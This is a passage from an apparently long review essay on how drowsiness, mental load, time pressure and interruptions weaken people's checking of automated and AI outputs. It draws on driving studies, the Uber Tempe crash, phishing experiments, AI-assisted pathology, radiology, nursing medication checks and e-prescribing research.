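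Attention can also drop before people have time to get tired. In *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* (Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher, 2017), 20 people drove a simulator for about five minutes at a time, sometimes by hand and sometimes with the car controlling its own steering and speed. The researchers warned them that the automation was not fully reliable. A tone sounded every second, and drivers pressed a button whenever they heard a high one.

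Electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's response to the high tones, in particular a wave called P3, which peaks about a third of a second after a sound and tends to be larger when a person gives the sound more attention. The wave was smaller during automated driving than during manual driving. If attention were a fixed supply, drivers should have had more left for the tones when the car was doing most of the driving. Solís-Marcos and colleagues cite a theory that the supply shrinks when a task demands little, a condition researchers call underload.

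A smaller brain response to a tone doesn't show that a driver would miss a pedestrian, and Solís-Marcos and colleagues say that the link needs further study. They cite more direct evidence from simulators. In one experiment, drivers who had spent less than five minutes in an automated car responded in a less controlled way to a possible collision than drivers who had been in control throughout.

An alternative to the underload explanation is that monitoring is hard, stressful work that drains attention over time. Many vigilance researchers hold this view, and people who do such work often describe it that way. Both explanations may apply within the same shift, with underload in the first minutes and exhaustion after an hour.

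### From the cockpit to the road

In 1972, an Eastern Air Lines jet crashed in clear weather while its crew concentrated on a warning light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues later reviewed incidents of suspected over-reliance on automation in a NASA database and judged that 77% probably involved a failure of vigilance. That figure may be too high, because an analyst who already suspects over-reliance is likely to see poor vigilance in the same report.

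The best-documented case on the road is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A test car with Uber's automated driving system hit her as she walked a bicycle across the road. One operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the system went wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, published its findings in November 2019.

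The operator had been streaming a television programme on a phone, and had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The operator last looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian and so did not correctly predict Herzberg's path. The operator was therefore looking away for nearly all the time a human had to make up for the software's error. The board concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

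The board concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because of the phone. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency, and traced all of this to an inadequate safety culture. Cameras inside the cars filmed the operators, but managers rarely reviewed the footage. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The board also listed Arizona's weak oversight of automated vehicle testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired as factors.

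We can't estimate from one crash how much a phone raises the risk, because nobody has a record of the trips on which operators watched television and nothing happened. But the Uber operator chose the second task, on a road the car had usually handled without help, whereas Parasuraman and colleagues assigned the tracking and fuel tasks in the gauge experiment. Reliable automation can cause the divided attention that makes its failures dangerous. People who leave an AI agent working in the background while they answer email make a similar choice, usually with their employer's approval.

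Drivers of partially automated cars do a milder version of the operator's job. The car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. For *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) interviewed 103 people who used Tesla's Autopilot and the more ambitious Full Self-Driving Beta. Many described taking over in time when the car braked for no reason, steered towards adjacent traffic or seemed about to make a mistake at a turn. Some also said that the car had switched its automation off because they were not paying attention.

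These interviews show that people can supervise such a system, at least some of the time. They don't provide a detection rate, because drivers can only describe the failures they noticed. Nordhoff also recruited through Tesla forums and social media, so the sample probably leans towards enthusiasts. Tesla had emailed drivers before they first used Full Self-Driving Beta, telling them to keep their hands on the wheel, pay extra attention and avoid complacency. Drivers may not follow such advice. In earlier research that Nordhoff reviews, some Autopilot users drove hands-free, moved the wheel just to feign attentiveness, or slept.

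Drivers may not notice the change in themselves. Nordhoff cites a study in which drivers did more secondary tasks as they got used to partial automation, according to both their own reports and objective measurements. Yet they also reported focusing more on the road. Dissanayake and colleagues found a similar gap among people overseeing a coding agent.

A product's name can affect what people consider safe. Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, compared the names of five partial automation systems. According to Nordhoff, people were most likely to think that secondary activities, such as taking their hands off the wheel, were safe when the system was called "Autopilot". The study surveyed beliefs, so it does not show that the name changes how people drive.

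In 2024, the Institute and researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published two studies in which volunteers drove partially automated cars on the road for about a month. Those with a Volvo were more likely to use their phones, eat or do other things when the automation was on than when they drove by hand. Some of this could be good judgement, since people tend to switch the automation on when the road is easy.

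In the other study, 14 people drove a Tesla about 12,000 miles on Autopilot and set off 3,858 attention reminders, or roughly one every three miles. The car measured attention mainly by small movements of the steering wheel, so a driver could silence a reminder by nudging the wheel. Over the weeks, drivers let fewer reminders escalate to more urgent ones, but in the seconds around each reminder they looked away from the road more, took both hands off the wheel more and did more unrelated things. They had learned how the reminders worked, and someone who saw only how promptly they responded would have thought they were becoming more attentive.

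The evidence from 14 drivers in one model of car is limited, and neither study counted missed hazards. Weak safeguards were common across the industry, though. In March 2024, the Institute rated 14 partial automation systems on how well they kept drivers attentive and prevented misuse, and gave 11 of them its lowest grade. Its criteria call for monitoring the driver's gaze as well as the hands. Drivers would find it harder to get past an eye-tracking camera by nudging the wheel, but the students who opened every reading and still accepted the wrong diagnosis would probably have passed a gaze check.

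## Do mental load and time pressure make people worse at judging messages and AI advice?

Someone might be checking an AI draft while trying to remember three figures from a meeting, which adds mental load, or with only two minutes left to send it, which adds time pressure. Unlike the Uber operator, this person is looking at the right thing, but may still judge it badly. Researchers have tested how mental load and deadlines affect people's judgment of phishing emails (fraudulent messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money) and advice from AI systems.

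### Judging emails with a full memory

*Phishing detection in multitasking contexts* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026; first published online in September 2025) reports two online experiments. According to Binghamton University's *Phishing emails and multitasking don’t mix, new study shows*, the 977 participants had to memorise numbers or work details while spotting phishing emails. LeadingAge Ohio's *Beware Phishing Scams* (2025) adds that some held eight digits in mind and others two. Those with more to remember judged the emails less accurately.

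Binghamton University and Parker (2025), in *Multitasking Raises Risk of Phishing, UAlbany Study Finds*, both write that accuracy "plummeted", but the statistics suggest a milder drop. Ahmad (2025), in *Under Pressure, Even Trained Users Miss the Signs of Phishing*, gives a p-value of 0.049 for the loss of accuracy in the first experiment, just under the usual 0.05 limit for statistical significance. (Ahmad used AI tools on the article, so its figures need some caution.) With hundreds of participants, a large effect would normally produce a much smaller p-value. If about half of the 977 people were in that experiment, in two equal groups, the gap was roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. The average person holding eight digits in memory would then have done better than about 43% of those holding two, compared with 50% if there were no effect. A gap that size would matter to a company that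 receives thousands of phishing emails, but an individual would hardly notice it.

Lu and colleagues based their experiments on memory-for-goals theory, according to which a goal fades from memory unless something revives it. A person absorbed in other work may therefore forget to look out for fraud. In the invoice example, this would be a failure of the first step, remembering to check.

The second experiment tested whether a short reminder would help. Half of the participants saw one before they turned to their inbox, along the lines of "Be cautious, some messages may be phishing attempts". They judged the emails more accurately, and the memory task reduced their accuracy less. The evidence for the reminder's effect (p < 0.001) is stronger than the evidence for the effect of the load.

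The reminder may have revived a forgotten goal, as Lu and colleagues argue, or it may simply have made people more suspicious. Accuracy alone can't show which. Suppose half of the emails are phishing, and a reader with a sensitivity of 2.0 and a neutral threshold for calling an email phishing judges 84% of them correctly. Accuracy falls to 74% if the threshold rises by 1.0, but also if the threshold stays neutral and sensitivity drops to 1.3. A reminder that lowered the raised threshold back to neutral would return accuracy to 84% without making anyone better at telling phishing from genuine emails. The share of genuine emails that people rejected would show which happened.

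The reminder also helped more with "gain-framed" emails, which offer something such as a gift card, than with "loss-framed" ones, which might warn that an account is about to be locked. Milena Head, one of the researchers, said in *Why our brains miss red flags about phishing* (Lawson, 2025) that threats already put people on their guard, while offers raise less immediate concern. But Jinglu Jiang, another of the researchers, told Binghamton University that threatening messages are the hardest to detect, no matter what people do.

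Both accounts fit the finding that reminders helped people less with threatening emails. If Head is right, people already catch most of these emails and need little help. If Jiang is right, people miss many of them and need something stronger than a reminder.

### How close is an email to an AI answer?

Participants in the phishing experiments did not check AI outputs, so applying the results to AI is an inference. The tasks are similar, though, because in both a person reads plausible text, usually while trying to get something else done, and has to notice a small sign that it is wrong. AI answers also usually have a friendly, helpful tone, which makes them more like an offer than a threat. In the chatbot experiment by Yazan and colleagues, a warm manner roughly doubled people's odds of agreeing with wrong answers.

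But a phishing email is fraudulent as a whole and often contains a clue, such as a strange sender address. The wrong invoice contained no such clue, so the manager had to compare it with the contract. That comparison uses the same working memory as remembering the digits. Mental load might therefore interfere more with checking an invoice than with judging an email. However, the manager asked for the invoice and knows that software wrote it, so they may be more prepared to check it than someone who receives an email they didn't ask for.

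### A busy inbox

Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Workload on Phishing Susceptibility*, used a more natural kind of load than remembering digits. They asked 26 people to play a temporary office worker organising an event from a colleague's inbox. Participants had 15 minutes to deal with 15 emails, and another 15 minutes to deal with 30. Each session included two phishing emails. The researchers mentioned that participants should report suspicious emails, but did not say that the experiment was about phishing.

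People spent an average of 11 seconds on each email in the busy session, compared with 21 in the quiet one. Of the 26 people, 8 clicked on a phishing link or attachment in the busy session and 12 did in the quiet one. The difference in clicks could easily be due to chance, but it does not support the prediction that busy people click more.

When people were busy, they ignored emails that seemed unrelated to the event. All eight people who clicked in the busy session clicked on a phishing email that looked relevant to the job. Afterwards, 14 of the 26 said that at least three of the four phishing emails had seemed irrelevant and that they had ignored them. Ignoring a phishing email protects someone as well as recognising it does, so the number of clicks is a poor measure of how well people judged the emails they read. A reviewer who has to send or reject an AI draft can't protect themselves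 by ignoring it. If anything, the drafts resemble the relevant emails, because they concern the work the reviewer is trying to finish.

The experiment is also a weak test of the effect of having less time to read, because most of the time people saved was on genuine emails. Their reading time for the phishing emails fell only from 6 seconds to 5.

Zhuo and colleagues review earlier studies with conflicting results. In a simulated phishing campaign at a healthcare organisation, staff workload was related to the likelihood of clicking. In another simulation, people under high mental load were less likely to be deceived when the load came from working out whether messages were legitimate. Mental load can come from thinking hard about the right question, so researchers need to report what causes the load as well as how heavy it is.

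### Verifying fewer alerts

*The Effect of Workload and Task Priority on Multitasking Performance* (Alami, El Iskandarani and Riggs, 2025) directly tested how workload affects people's handling of AI outputs. Thirty people controlled simulated drones while doing several tasks at once. An AI system raised alerts to help with one task, and could explain them by showing basic information about what it had detected. Each participant worked at three levels of workload, and at each level the researchers gave the AI-assisted task either high or low priority.

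As workload rose, people did worse at the AI-assisted task and relied on the AI more, especially when the task had low priority. They also verified a smaller share of the alerts, although many were false. Alami and colleagues regard part of this as sensible, since handing work to the AI frees a busy person for other things. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false alert does and what the person gets done in the time saved.

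Workload made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's explanations, but the priority of the task did. This suggests that people open explanations for the tasks they think matter, however busy they are. Priority may also have played a role in the 1993 gauge experiment, where the automated task had low priority.

When people skip checking alerts, their measured sensitivity can fall even if their judgement is as good as before. People verified fewer alerts in this experiment, which suggests that skipped checks caused at least some of the harm. They may also have been worse at judging the alerts they did check.

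### Pathologists and a ten-second clock

Workload of this kind takes up both attention and time, while a deadline on a single task comes closer to limiting only time. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. The experts first judged 20 images on their own, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. The AI was a real model that was very accurate on about half of the images and often badly wrong on the rest.

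For half of the images, a ten-second countdown ran across the top of the page. Ten seconds was the average time per image for the fastest person in a pilot test. The image blurred after 7.5 seconds, but participants could still enter an estimate after the countdown ended.

The researchers measured how far each expert moved from their own earlier estimate towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (full agreement with the AI). An expert who first estimated 20%, saw the AI's estimate of 40% and then answered 30% would score 0.5. The average score rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it, which in this example would raise the final answer from 29.8% to 31%. The increase was statistically significant (p = 0.005 in a one-tailed test, which looks only for a change in the predicted direction) but small. Experts were about as confident in their answers with the countdown as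 without it.

Two further papers draw on the same experiment, so the three are not independent confirmations. The newest, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), left out judgements for which the score is undefined and found a rise from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017).

More agreement with the AI did not clearly mean more mistakes. When the experts worked alone, the countdown increased their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points, which was barely significant in a one-tailed test. With the AI's help, their error rose from 11.7 to 12.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The countdown made the experts' own estimates worse but did not affect the AI's, so they could reasonably give the AI's somewhat more weight.

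Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, counted how often experts gave a correct estimate alone and then followed the AI to a wrong one. They treated an estimate of the share of tumour cells as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a common DNA test. Experts made this kind of error in 19 of 280 judgements with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it.

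That rate of 7% understates how easily the AI could mislead an expert, because the 280 judgements include ones where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. In those cases, the AI could not turn a right answer into a wrong one. Experts made 19 errors of this kind in each condition, and their answers were off by an average of 28 percentage points under the countdown and 19 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues did not test whether this difference was significant because there were so few cases.

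The experts gave all of the AI's estimates more weight, which in signal detection terms looks more like a greater willingness to accept estimates than a loss of sensitivity, the ability to tell good estimates from bad ones. But an expert who moves part of the way towards an estimate neither accepts nor rejects it, so the agreement score can't be used to calculate a detection rate or a false alarm rate.

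### Rushing with time to spare

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 online workers whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person gave an answer, saw the AI's verdict and then gave a final answer. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. For some reviews, participants earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. One group saw the AI's verdict alone, another saw it with the words that influenced it highlighted, and a third with a short explanation written by ChatGPT.

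Haduong and Smith measured how often people who were initially wrong switched to the AI's correct verdict, and how often people who were initially right kept their answer when the AI was wrong. Both rates fell significantly under the time limit in the group with ChatGPT's explanations. The time limit made no significant difference in the other two groups.

Under the time limit, people switched to the AI's correct verdicts less often and accepted more of its wrong ones. The researchers conclude that the limit made people rely more on the AI, and some participants said the same, including one who went along with the AI on the timed reviews. But greater trust alone would have made people switch to the correct verdicts more often. In signal detection terms, false alarms rose while detection fell, and a shift of threshold can't produce that combination. People's sensitivity, meaning their ability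 to tell right verdicts from wrong ones, must have dropped, at least for verdicts that contradicted their first answer.

This is the clearest sign in these experiments that pressure makes people worse at telling right AI outputs from wrong ones. But the task was very hard. People without help get about 55% of such reviews right, and guessing would get 50%. Each participant also saw only about two cases of each kind under the time limit, and ChatGPT could write an equally fluent explanation for either verdict. The result may not apply to a reviewer who can check a figure against a contract.

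On average, participants spent about 20 of the 30 seconds they were allowed on each timed review, and about 30 seconds on each of the others. Haduong and Smith attribute the worse performance to rushing, and suggest that people were anxious about missing the deadline. If so, a visible clock can distract people as well as limit their time.

Taking more time didn't help much either. In another condition, participants lost money for each wrong answer. They took 40% longer over their first answer, but their accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because fake hotel reviews contain few reliable clues.

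Earlier experiments on time pressure also had conflicting results. Rosbach and colleagues cite one from 2008 in which people relied more on automation when time was short, and one by Rieger and Manzey from 2022 in which they relied on it less. One possible reason is that checking a recommendation takes longer than working without it in some tasks and less time in others.

The effect of time pressure may also depend on when people are short of time. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), on AI in emergency medical services, cites research in which people relied more on an AI's suggestions if they had little time to look at the problem beforehand. They were less likely to follow a suggestion blindly if they had enough time after seeing it. The pathologists saw the AI's estimate and the image on the screen together, so time pressure left them less time both to examine the image and to consider the estimate.

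### Lost time or lost attention?

Of these experiments, the phishing ones come closest to testing lost attention alone, because holding eight digits in mind doesn't reduce the time available. But people may have hurried through the emails to get back to the digits before they forgot them. The pathologists mainly lost time, since the image may have blurred before they finished with it, but the countdown may also have distracted them. None of the experiments cleanly separates the effects of lost attention from those of lost time.

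How to help a distracted reviewer depends on whether they lack time or attention. A later deadline would help the manager in the budget meeting if they miss the wrong rate because they have only a few seconds to look at the invoice. But if they miss it because they are thinking about the meeting, they could look at the invoice for several minutes and still not notice the error.

An experiment could separate these by giving undistracted people exactly as much time as distracted people choose to take. Each member of a matched group would have a partner in the distracted group, and would see each output for as long as the partner had looked at it. The percentages in this table are invented to show how the comparison works:

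| Group | Second task | Time with each output | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undistracted | None | As long as they like | 80% |
| Matched | None | Same as a distracted partner | 70% |
| Distracted | Yes | As long as they like | 55% |

The matched group has the same amount of time as the distracted group but can give the task its full attention. In this example, lost time would account for the 10-point gap between the undistracted and matched groups, and lost attention for the 15-point gap between the matched and distracted groups. If the matched group caught only 55%, the same as the distracted group, lost time would explain the whole 25-point drop.

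A fourth group could do the second task but have to keep each output open for as long as undistracted people usually do. If this group caught 80% of errors, extra time would be enough to fix the problem, whatever its cause.

For a fair comparison, the matched group must not see a clock, because a countdown might make people rush as the hotel-review participants did. If distracted people look at an output in several short glances, their partners need the same glances, since one uninterrupted look of the same total length may be more useful. Like any test of checking, this one also needs correct outputs and a record of which evidence people opened.

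Researchers who use a second task to add mental load should decide at random who gets it. *Precision Proactivity* (2025) describes people using ChatGPT for a financial valuation under time pressure, with mental load that varied naturally between people. Without random assignment, high load might make people work badly, or struggling with the work might cause high load.

Adding a second task is not always a reliable way to study mental load. In the two online experiments in *Why Combining Text and Visualization Could Improve Bayesian Reasoning* (2023), people memorised a pattern of dots while solving probability problems. The memory task did not reveal the differences in mental load that the researchers expected from earlier work. They recommend adjusting its difficulty to each person's ability, because a task that is too easy adds no load and one that is too hard overwhelms people. They also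 point to second tasks that don't involve recall. These are harder to cheat on than a task like memorising eight digits, which someone at home can write down.

If the effect of load is as small as I roughly estimated from the phishing study, the experiment would also need nearly 500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it with a simple two-group comparison. Zhuo and colleagues needed fewer because they compared each person with themselves, but a study of 26 people could still easily miss an effect of that size.

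## What does an interruption do to a check that is under way?

A manager who returns to a half-checked invoice after an interruption may have plenty of time to finish but not remember how far they got. Most experiments on this problem used puzzles or simulated hospital work, and none used generative AI. In the closest one, a prescribing system gave medical students wrong advice and also interrupted them.

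### How a suspended goal fades

The memory-for-goals theory that Lu and colleagues applied to phishing comes from *Memory for goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002). A goal here is a mental note of something a person intends to do, such as comparing line 7 of an invoice with the contract. Altmann and Trafton argue that people forget and confuse goals just as they do other memories. Many earlier theories assumed instead that people store unfinished goals in a stack, so that finishing the top one always uncovers the one below. Someone with such a memory would return from any interruption to exactly the right place.

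In their model, each goal has a level of activation, and people act on whichever goal is most active at the time. The formula for activation is:

m = ln(n/√T)

Here m is the activation, ln is the natural logarithm, n is the number of times the person has brought the goal to mind, and T is the time since they formed it. During an interruption T keeps growing, but n stays the same unless the person thinks about the suspended task.

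Suppose the manager reaches line 7 of a long invoice and, four times in four seconds, retrieves the goal of checking that line. The goal's activation is then ln(4/√4) = 0.69. A colleague asks a question, and the manager doesn't think about line 7 for 32 seconds. The goal is now 36 seconds old, and its activation has fallen to ln(4/√36) = −0.41. In the model, a person needs a reminder to retrieve a goal whose activation is below zero. The drop of 1.1 is the same in any unit of time, but the two values depend on the unit, so the example illustrates how a goal fades and doesn't predict when a real manager will forget.

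As goals age, they also become harder to tell apart. Suppose the manager formed the goal of checking line 6 ten seconds before the goal for line 7, and retrieved it four times too. The goal for line 7 is more active by 0.63 when the colleague starts speaking, but by only 0.12 when the conversation ends, because ten seconds makes little difference between two older memories. Activation also fluctuates at random. With the noise that Altmann and Trafton assume, and no other goals or reminders, the goal for line 7 would be more active than the one for line 6 about 80% of the time before the interruption and 57% after it. Going back to line 6 would waste a few seconds, but a manager who jumps ahead to line 8 leaves line 7 unchecked.

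Any cue the person associates with the goal, such as a cursor resting on line 7, can make the goal active again, but the person has to notice it before leaving the task and again on returning. Altmann and Trafton therefore expect the "interruption lag" to matter. This is the time between an alert and the interruption itself, such as the few seconds between a phone ringing and the person answering it. A manager who uses those seconds to mark line 7 should find it more easily afterwards.

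Altmann and Trafton tested the model on existing data from people solving, uninterrupted, a puzzle that involves moving discs between pegs. Williams and Drew (2017), in *Distraction in diagnostic radiology*, write that later experiments have successfully tested many of the model's predictions about interruptions.

### Losing one's place in three seconds

Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, tested how short an interruption can be and still make people lose their place. They had 300 students repeatedly apply seven simple rules in a fixed order, each rule represented by a letter of the word UNRAVEL. At U, for example, the student said whether a character was underlined or in italics, and at R whether a character was red or yellow. Nothing on the screen showed which rule came next.

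After every six steps or so, a box appeared and the student had to copy characters into it. 200 of the students copied four characters each time, and the other 100 copied two. The table gives the share of steps on which students applied a rule out of order.

| Interruption | Average length | First step afterwards | Later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying four characters | 4.4 seconds | 5.8% | 1.8% |
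| Copying two letters | 2.8 seconds | 4.3% | 2.0% |

The longer interruptions caused about one extra slip in every 25, and the shorter ones about one in every 43. The effect was gone by the second step.

When students applied the right rule, they answered as accurately as before. They took only about 0.3 seconds longer after the four-character interruptions, and no longer after the two-letter ones. If the same happens when people check AI outputs, interrupted reviewers will judge the lines they check as well as ever but may skip others, and nobody watching will see anything unusual.

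Memory fading over time can't fully explain these slips, because copying two letters took no longer than an ordinary step of the task. Altmann and colleagues suggest that thinking about one step normally brings the next to mind, and that an interruption breaks this connection.

Some of the slips would do a reviewer little harm, because repeating a check takes time but doesn't let an error through. After the longer interruptions, students were more likely to repeat the step they had just done than to skip one, while the reverse was true when nothing had interrupted them.

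### Notifications that go unanswered

Altmann and colleagues give the example of someone whose phone rings during a conversation and who switches it off without answering. Reading a notification and swiping it away probably takes about as long as copying two letters, so it may also be enough to make a reviewer lose their place. If the manager hears a buzz but doesn't look at the phone, the interruption is weaker than any in the experiment, because the invoice stays in view.

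An ignored notification could also do harm if the manager wonders who the message is from, because finding out becomes a new goal that stays unfinished until they look at the phone. New goals tend to be more active than old ones, so this one may keep coming back to mind during the check and divide the manager's attention, as a second task would. This follows from the model, but the experiment with the copied letters didn't test it, because students always finished the interrupting task.

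People who answer an interruption can also divide their attention when it starts. In *Quantifying the costs of interruption during diagnostic radiology interpretation* (Drew, Williams and colleagues, 2018), several radiologists kept examining a scan while they listened to a caller describe another patient. An AI agent's permission prompt can interrupt someone's other work in much the same way.

### Interrupted radiologists

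Radiologists often get phone calls from colleagues while checking images for signs of disease. Williams and Drew cite a study in which radiologists on overnight duty received an average of 72 calls in a 12-hour shift, or one every ten minutes.

Williams and Drew asked 26 students without medical training to look for small lumps, called nodules, in 20 lung scans. During half of the scans, the students had to stop and judge whether ten sums were correct, which took about 38 seconds. Not counting the time spent on the sums, they spent 14 seconds longer on an interrupted scan than on an uninterrupted one, an increase of 8%. They missed an average of 1.8 nodules per scan with the interruption and 1.9 without it, so the interruption had no measurable effect on detection.

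Eye tracking showed that after the sums, the students went back to the quarter of the lung they had been searching only 23% of the time, about what chance would produce. In normal searching, they stayed in the same quarter from one glance to the next 72% of the time. For the first 30 seconds after they resumed, they also spent more of their glances on places they had already examined. They had lost their place, but they made up for it by searching some areas again, which they could do because they had unlimited time for each scan.

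Drew and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 18 radiologists, who had 45 minutes to work through 11 cases. Four of the cases contained findings that other radiologists had missed in practice. About three minutes into two of these four, the phone rang and a recorded voice asked for a quick opinion on another patient, which took about two minutes. The first call added more than two further minutes to the interrupted case, but the calls had no measurable effect on diagnostic accuracy. After an interruption, radiologists looked more at the screen with their dictated report and less at the scans, perhaps to work out where they had left off.

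The experiment could easily have missed an effect on accuracy. It included few radiologists, and each case had only one or two abnormalities. Drew and colleagues point out that a single call was unlikely to come just as a radiologist was about to find one.

Hospital records are less reassuring. Drew and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Balint and colleagues, which found that shifts with more phone calls also had more reports where radiologists disagreed about the diagnosis. The calls may have caused the errors, but a busy night also brings more patients and less rest, and either could lead to mistakes.

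Both sets of results could be right if interruptions mainly take up time. If each of 72 calls took two minutes and added another two to the interrupted case, they would take nearly five hours of a 12-hour shift. That estimate is probably too high, because only the first call in the experiment clearly added time. But a radiologist who loses even half that time has to hurry through the remaining scans or leave some for the next shift.

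### Nurses who check medicines

Prakash, Koczmara and colleagues (2014), in *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration*, had 18 cancer nurses check medicine labels against doctors' orders, a task much like checking an invoice against a contract. The nurses worked in a realistic mock-up of their ward, with coloured water or saline in place of the drugs and actors playing patients, relatives and colleagues. Each nurse did the checks both with and without interruptions, and came across one planted error of each type in each condition.

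| Planted error | Nurses who missed it without interruptions | Nurses who missed it with interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong medicine name | 3 of 18 | 6 of 18 |
| Wrong dose | 4 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Wrong volume in syringe | 9 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Wrong volume in portable pump | 10 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Wrong patient | 7 of 18 | 6 of 18 |

Across all five types, nurses missed 37% of the errors without interruptions and 54% with them. Only the increases for the two volume checks were statistically significant. The experiment had too few nurses to rule out smaller effects on the other checks.

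The number of interruptions doesn't explain the pattern. Nurses were interrupted four times during the dose check, including by a phone call and a doctor's request, and missed no more errors than before. But a single request from a relative during the syringe check came with a large increase in misses. Prakash and colleagues suggest that nurses are more vigilant about names and doses than about other details. If so, interruptions do the most harm to the checks people consider least important. Similarly, nurses on the real ward had often left out a comparison when interrupted, such as the one with the patient's armband.

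The researchers didn't count false alarms, so we can't tell whether the nurses' sensitivity fell, their acceptance threshold rose or they skipped more checks.

Studies of nurses at work have found similar associations. Prakash and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Westbrook and colleagues that linked interruptions to errors in giving medicines, such as a wrong drug, dose or infusion rate. According to *Workflow interruption and nurses’ mental workload in electronic health record tasks*, nurses who were interrupted more often while using electronic records also made more errors and near errors, although they could correct 68% of the errors themselves. Interruptions may be more common when the work is harder, so neither study can show how many of the errors were caused by interruptions.

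### Wrong advice and an interruption together

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, combined interruptions with wrong advice from a computer. They asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list included one medicine that was unsafe for that patient, which the students were supposed to leave out. The students could look up any medicine in a built-in drug reference, which contained the information needed to spot the danger.

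The computer gave no advice for three patients. For another three, it correctly warned about the unsafe medicine. For the last three, it failed to warn about the unsafe medicine and wrongly warned about a safe one. The researchers had told students that the warnings were highly accurate but sometimes wrong, and that they should always check them against the drug reference.

In each group of three patients, one had a short list of medicines, one had a long list, and one had a short list with an interruption. The student was interrupted while reading about a medicine and had to find three pieces of information, remember them and calculate a dose before carrying on. The table compares the two patients with short lists.

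| Computer's advice | Missed the unsafe medicine without an interruption | Missed it with an interruption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 54.8% |
| Correct | 7.5% | 8.2% |
| Wrong | 79.2% | 79.3% |

Wrong advice made students far more likely to miss the unsafe medicine, but interruptions made no measurable difference. Interruptions did not make the false warnings more persuasive either. Students left out the safe medicine in 69% of cases without an interruption and 59% with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

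These results don't show that interruptions are harmless. The researchers had planned for enough students to detect a difference of 25 percentage points between wrong advice and no advice. Without advice, interrupted students missed the unsafe medicine about nine points more often than uninterrupted students, which could be chance (p = 0.2) or a real effect that the experiment was too small to confirm. With wrong advice, the two figures are almost identical, but I estimate that the results are still compatible with an effect of up to about ten points in either direction.

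The way the interruption was triggered may also have hidden some harm. It appeared only if a student opened the drug reference, and the researchers excluded cases where it never appeared, including 36 of the 120 without advice. As a result, only the uninterrupted results include cases where the student looked nothing up. Students who don't look things up tend to miss more.

When the advice was wrong, many of the interruptions probably could do little damage, because the students had never started checking the unsafe medicine. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, analysed what students looked up when they were not interrupted. For patients with short lists, 52% opened the page about the unsafe medicine when they had no advice, compared with 17.5% when the advice was wrong. If interrupted students behaved similarly, most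 of those with wrong advice were reading about some other medicine when the interruption came.

The same analysis helps explain why wrong advice did so much harm. Across short and long lists, students missed the unsafe medicine 47% of the time without advice and 77% of the time with wrong advice. If wrong advice had changed only how often students opened the right page, and those who did and didn't open it had missed errors at the same rates as before, the overall miss rate would have risen only to about 54%. Most of the increase came from students who never opened the page, who missed 83% of the unsafe medicines with wrong advice and 57% without any. Without a warning from the computer, they may have thought less about the danger themselves. The students who stopped looking things up may also have been the ones who most needed to.

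Among students who opened the right page, 46% of those given wrong advice still missed the danger, compared with 35% of those given no advice. Manzey and colleagues also found that some students accepted a wrong diagnosis even after opening readings that contradicted it.

Lyell and colleagues suggest that interrupted students recovered easily because their half-finished prescriptions were still on the screen and they had enough time to work out what to do next. An earlier prescribing experiment by Magrabi, Li and colleagues (2010) also detected no effect of interruptions, and they thought cues on the screen might have helped. Someone who returns to an AI draft may have no such cues to how far they had got, because the draft looks the same however many of its lines they have checked.

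### Why the results conflict

Altmann and colleagues write that earlier experiments usually found that interruptions slowed people down without causing errors, the opposite of their own result. Many of those experiments had more detailed displays that let people work out where they had been if they took the time. In the UNRAVEL task, the screen didn't show this, so people carried on at once and sometimes made errors. A study that counts only errors will therefore miss much of the harm when people have time to recover, and one that measures only speed will miss it when they don't.

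According to the memory-for-goals model, longer interruptions should do more harm, and some evidence supports this. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) interrupted people who were solving a puzzle and found that they took longer to retrieve their goal after longer or more complex interruptions. Williams and Drew, however, found that the difficulty of the interrupting task did not affect how much time people lost on lung scans. An easy interruption may already make people lose track of where they were looking, so a harder one would disrupt little more.

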